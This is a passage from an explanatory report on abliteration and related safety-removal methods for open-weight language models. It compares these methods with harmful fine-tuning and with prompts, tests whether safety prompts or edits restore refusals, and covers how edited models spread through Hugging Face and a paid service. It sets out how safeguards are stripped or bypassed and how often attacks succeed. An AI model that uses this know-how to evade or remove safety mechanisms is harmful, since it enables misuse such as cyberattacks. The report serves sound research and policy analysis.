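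Supervised fine-tuning did the most damage, but the comparison may overstate how much it usually does. Kabir and Tiganj kept training the fine-tuned models until they were nearly as compliant as the others, which made the damage worse, and they trained each version only once. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmful fine-tuning removed safeguards with very little loss of ability.

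The methods also differed in whether the models still recognised harm. Kabir and Tiganj showed the models harmful requests and asked how far each request broke safety rules and how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it. The models' ratings stayed close to the originals' after reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning largely removed their ability to recognise harm. Abliteration left this ability almost unchanged in Llama and weakened it in Qwen. An abliterated model can therefore judge that a request deserves a refusal and still answer it, which Zhao and colleagues had not tested in their work on harmfulness and refusal.

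Adding the original refusal direction back to the activations strongly restored refusals in the abliterated models, partly restored them in the models trained with reinforcement learning, and did not restore them in the models trained with supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that abliteration leaves much of the refusal mechanism in place, while supervised fine-tuning changes the model more widely.

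### What prompts cost

A prompt can make a model's answers worse, but the effect ends when the operator removes the prompt. Young cites a study of models trained to refuse harmless topics. Jailbreaks got the models to answer but reduced their accuracy by up to 92%. An ordinary system prompt may reduce accuracy far less.

Li and colleagues asked models to name the type of weakness in a piece of code, and their results allow a rough comparison between changing a prompt's wording and editing a model's weights. With ordinary wording, the original Gemma was right 23.0% of the time. Saying that the review was authorised, which a user might do to avoid a refusal, lowered this to 17.3%. Using the abliterated model with the ordinary wording lowered it to 18.0%, a similar drop. Refusals can't explain either drop, because about 97% of the answers from each version were usable. In Qwen3.6-27B, the same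 two changes each raised accuracy from 12.0% to 14.5%.

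## What survives new instructions, copying and further training

An operator can give an abliterated model a system prompt telling it to be careful. This restores much of the caution that the edit removed in some models, and almost none in others.

### Safety prompts on edited models

Llama-2's default safety prompt cut the edited 7B model's attack success rate from 79.9% to 22.6%, while Qwen 7B's default prompt had little effect. Arditi and colleagues first suspected that the wording caused the difference, because Llama-2's prompt lists kinds of content to avoid and Qwen's only tells the model it is a helpful assistant. They tested this by giving Llama-2's prompt to two edited Qwen models.

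| Edited model | Attack success with Qwen's prompt | Attack success with Llama-2's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 75.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 78.0% |

The differences are 6 and 10 of the 159 test requests, and Arditi and colleagues did not consider them significant. The wording alone therefore can't explain why the prompt worked so well on Llama-2.

They also tried 12 system-prompt settings on both 7B models. These included no prompt, an empty one, several shortened versions of Llama-2's prompt and one that made safety the top priority. Attack success averaged 76.7% on the edited Qwen (standard deviation 5.9 points) and 30.0% on the edited Llama-2 (standard deviation 23.3 points).

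Part of that spread comes from the setting with no prompt. If Llama-2 scored 79.9% there, as in the main test, the other 11 settings averaged

(12 × 30.0 − 79.9) / 11 = 25.5%

and their standard deviation was still about 18 points. Safety prompts usually worked on the edited Llama-2, but how well they worked depended heavily on the wording.

These figures count harmful answers, not refusals. With a safety prompt, the edited Llama-2 may sometimes have given a harmless answer instead of refusing.

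### How a prompt can work without the refusal direction

The edit stops the model from writing along the refusal direction, so a safety prompt that still works must act in some other way. The direction may cover only some refusals. The chat templates that Arditi and colleagues list contain no system prompt, so they probably calculated the direction from requests that Llama-2 refused without being told to. Refusals that follow an instruction may rely on other directions. This would fit with Wang and colleagues' finding that instructed refusals were hard to control, even with five directions.

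A model may also follow a safety prompt as it would any other instruction. It doesn't need safety training to decline off-topic questions when its system prompt says to, and the same ability could let an abliterated model decline harmful ones. This would explain why the result depends so much on the model. Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 may respond more strongly to system prompts than other models, and they leave a systematic study to others.

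In Qwen's case, the edit may have removed every mechanism that produces refusals, or the model may have largely ignored the prompt. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Evidence from later models

Kabir and Tiganj tested a similar instruction on abliterated versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before each harmful request, they asked the model to consider whether the request was unsafe, whether a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether an answer would enable harm. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The instruction lowered Qwen's score moderately and Llama's by more.

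This fits their finding that abliteration weakened Qwen's ability to recognise harmful requests but left Llama's almost unchanged. A prompt that asks a model to think about harm should work better if the model can still recognise harm. The models trained with harmful reinforcement learning also kept this ability, and they responded strongly too. Their scores fell from 5.0 to 1.0 in Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 in Llama.

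The models given harmful fine-tuning fit the explanation less well. Kabir and Tiganj say that they hardly responded, which is true of Qwen, whose score fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. But Llama's score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, even though fine-tuning had largely removed its ability to recognise harm. Llama had also lost most of its mathematical ability, so the longer prompt may have confused it rather than made it careful.

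Both original models date from 2024. Young's tests of edited models from 2025 and 2026 all used the same short system prompt, so they don't show whether a safety prompt would restore refusals in newer models.

A safety prompt lasts only as long as the operator keeps it. Arditi and colleagues point out that an attacker who has the weights can leave it out. The prompt is more useful to someone who runs an edited model for other people and wants the model to keep some limits.

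### A protective edit and an instruction together

A weight edit can also make a model less willing to follow harmful instructions. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) made separate edits to make models resist instructions to lie and instructions to give sexist answers.

For the edit against sexism, they gave each model 25 questions about gender, once with an instruction to answer in a sexist way and once with an instruction to answer fairly. For each input to a weight matrix, they measured the average activity under the harmful instruction, *F*, and under the fair one, *T*. They then calculated

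*c* = *vF* − (1 − *v*)*T*, with *v* = *r* / (1 + *r*)

The contrast *c* is positive only when *F* is more than 1/*r* times *T*. In the edit against lying, *r* was 0.37, so an input's activity under the order to lie (*F*) had to be more than about 2.7 times *T*. For example, when *T* = 2, the contrast is 0.16 at *F* = 6 and −0.11 at *F* = 5.

Each weight's score is *c* multiplied by the weight's size. In each matrix, the software rescales the 4% of weights with the highest scores. Depending on the setting, this shrinks them, sets them to zero or reverses their sign. Like abliteration, the method needs no example answers or training steps.

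The researchers compared the edit with a system prompt that asked for fair, non-sexist answers. The table gives the share of sexist answers to 116 test items.

| Model | No change | Fairness prompt | Weight edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 37.9% | 32.8% | 5.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.5% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3-3B | 50.0% | 23.3% | 21.6% | 14.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 72.4% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
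| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.2% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 5.2% |
| Average | 57.9% | 30.2% | 24.3% | 11.9% |

The combination worked best on every model. If the prompt and the edit had acted independently, Llama's rate would have been 84.5% × (37.9 / 84.5) × (32.8 / 84.5), or 14.7%, and the average over the five models would have been 14.5%. The measured average was slightly better, at 11.9%, so the effects of the two changes do not seem to overlap.

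The tests on lying measured whether a protective instruction still worked when the model was also given a harmful one. On a set of general-knowledge questions that came with orders to lie, the unedited models answered honestly 54.5% of the time on average. With a system prompt demanding honesty, the average was 53.8%, while the edit raised it to 79.4%. On another set, the prompt raised honest answers from 63.0% to 77.4%, and the edit raised them to 84.9%.

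The edit was less reliable in multi-turn conversations. It helped Llama and Qwen, but the edited Phi and Falcon models answered honestly slightly less often than the originals. It also made four models 8 to 29 percentage points less likely to write false statements for legitimate purposes, mostly because they corrected the facts instead. The edits against sexism reduced MMLU accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points.

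Changing or deleting a prompt can't undo this kind of edit, so the edit is useful to a company that controls the weights but not what users type. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues assume that nobody replaces those weights, but the operator of a local machine can load the original file.

### What goes with a copy

Every copy of the model file contains the weight edit, whether or not the recipient knows about it. A system prompt is passed on only if someone includes it in the settings or the chat template, and the recipient can delete it.

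When an operator switches to a different model, however, a prompt carries over more easily than an abliteration edit. The same system prompt or roleplay text can be used with almost any chat model, but a refusal direction describes only the model it came from, so someone has to calculate and apply the edit again when a developer releases new weights. The prompt may still have a different effect on the new model. Bosco and Srinivasan's persona prompt worked on Mistral-7B but hardly ever on Llama-3.1-8B.

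### Compression and merging

People often compress a model before running it locally, usually by rounding its weights so that each takes up less memory. Rounding changes the weights slightly, so it can bring back a small component along the refusal direction.

In the earlier worked example, rounding the edited weights reintroduces only a small component along *r*. With *r* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the edit changed the columns of a matrix to (−0.64, 0.48, 1) and (−1.6, 1.2, 1), neither of which has a component along *r*. Rounding every number to the nearest half gives (−0.5, 0.5, 1) and (−1.5, 1, 1), whose components are 0.1 and −0.1, compared with 4.4 and 1 before the edit.

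If the rounding errors are random with standard deviation *σ*, their component along *r* also has standard deviation *σ*, because *r* has length 1. This component is noise unrelated to the values the edit removed, so an abliterated model should stay abliterated after moderate compression. Severe compression can change a model's behaviour in many ways. This argument rests only on arithmetic, and measuring the effect would require testing the same edited model before and after compression.

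Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, often by averaging them, and it could undo much more of the edit. In the example, averaging the edited matrix with the original gives columns with components of 2.2 and 0.5, half their original values. Averaging with another fine-tuned version of the same model would probably have a similar effect, as long as that version's matrix still has a component along the direction. How much refusal would return is harder to predict, since the number of refusals may not be proportional to the size of the component. Merging two versions that both lack the component would not restore it.

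### Further training

Abliteration is a one-time edit that sets the weight matrices' component along the refusal direction to zero. Later fine-tuning can change those matrices in any direction, including that one. Whether refusals return should depend mainly on whether the training rewards them.

Fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers gives the model little reason to start refusing again. Training on refusals might restore them quite easily, because Kabir and Tiganj restored many of them just by putting the refusal direction back into the activations. They ran the original and the edited model on the same request, measured how far each one's activations extended along the direction, and shifted the edited model's activation *x*:

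*x*′ = *x* + *λ*(*a* − *b*)*r*

Here *a* is the original model's component, *b* is the edited model's, and *λ* sets the strength. When *λ* is 1, the edited model's component equals the original's. The edited models' later layers could therefore still turn the signal into a refusal. Retraining could also create a new way to refuse, since developers have trained models to refuse without the direction, as in the defence by Yu and colleagues.

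The closest evidence comes from 50 extra training steps that taught Kabir and Tiganj's reinforcement-learning models to admit their limits. The training used just 16 prompts involving unavailable tools, impossible actions, false premises or missing information. Afterwards, Qwen still complied with 73.6% of harmful requests, down from 74.4%, and Llama with 75.6%, down from 80.7%.

Learning to decline impossible tasks therefore did little to restore refusals of harmful ones, but the training was short and these models had not been abliterated. Kabir and Tiganj did not train their abliterated models further, so it remains uncertain how an abliterated model would respond to such training.

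Further training can also weaken an unchanged system prompt by changing how the model responds to instructions. An operator who fine-tunes a model would need to test the old prompt again.

### Edited models on Hugging Face

Most people who use an edited model don't need to edit it themselves. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the platform had more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July 2026. The last tag refers to the tool Heretic. This count indicates how common the labels are, but not how much each model still refuses. A model tagged "uncensored" could also have been fine-tuned rather than abliterated.

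Hugging Face's rules concern what a model is for, not how often it refuses. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a ban on content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. An abliterated model can help with those things without having been made for them, so Hugging Face has to decide whether the ban applies.

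It has considerable freedom to do so. ConductAtlas reads the policy as letting Hugging Face restrict a model case by case, without defined criteria, even if the model does not clearly break a listed rule. Hugging Face can also suspend accounts, and users can complain about its decisions. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes milder measures, including a way for users to flag content and a "Not For All Audiences" tag that helps people avoid violent and sexual material.

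Enforcement appears uneven. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an edited version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Another edited GLM-5.3 from the same account stayed up, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Its creator claimed it refused 7.5% of harmful requests. Stokel-Walker also found models from other accounts that were openly marketed for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

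Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering edited models to everyone on a mass scale goes further. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues estimated that abliterating a 70-billion-parameter model took less than $5 of computing, which supports his first point. His second is also plausible, because downloading an edited model requires less knowledge than making the edit, even with an automated tool.

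*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the same report, includes two other views. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits of these models do not justify the risks, and notes that publishers lose control of a model once they release it. Arditi wants researchers to look for a middle course between full developer control and almost no restrictions, so that people can customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

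### Why removing a page does not recall copies

Downloading a model puts a complete copy on the user's machine. The copy runs without contacting Hugging Face, so it keeps working after the platform deletes the model's page. Anyone who has a copy can upload it elsewhere, or to Hugging Face again under another name.

Copies of image models have outlasted a ban by the site that hosted them. In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment processors. Some users had used these models to make pornography of people without their consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised on Discord to save the models and then uploaded them to Hugging Face. Civitai had given uploaders a short period before it deleted the models, which also gave others time to copy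 them.

Removing an edited model from the main platform can still make it harder to find, especially for people who search only there. But even if every copy disappeared, someone could make it again from the original weights. A model's safeguards can also be easy to bypass. In an Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic sells competing models, so it has a commercial interest in that finding.

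### Edited models as a paid service

People can now use edited models without downloading anything. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, reports that a company in Palo Alto released a hosted model in August 2026 that it says does security work other models refuse. It added a cheaper one in October. The company edits open-weight models from Chinese developers and presents the results as tools for defending computer systems, but Wright cites a TechCrunch test that found its AI would also help with stealing passwords and growing a dangerous pathogen.

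A hosted service has a provider again, and that provider could watch for misuse or close accounts. This company advertises that it does not retain prompts or responses, which would limit its ability to investigate misuse later. Customers also lose access to the edited model if the company replaces it or shuts down, while anyone who has the edited file can keep using it.
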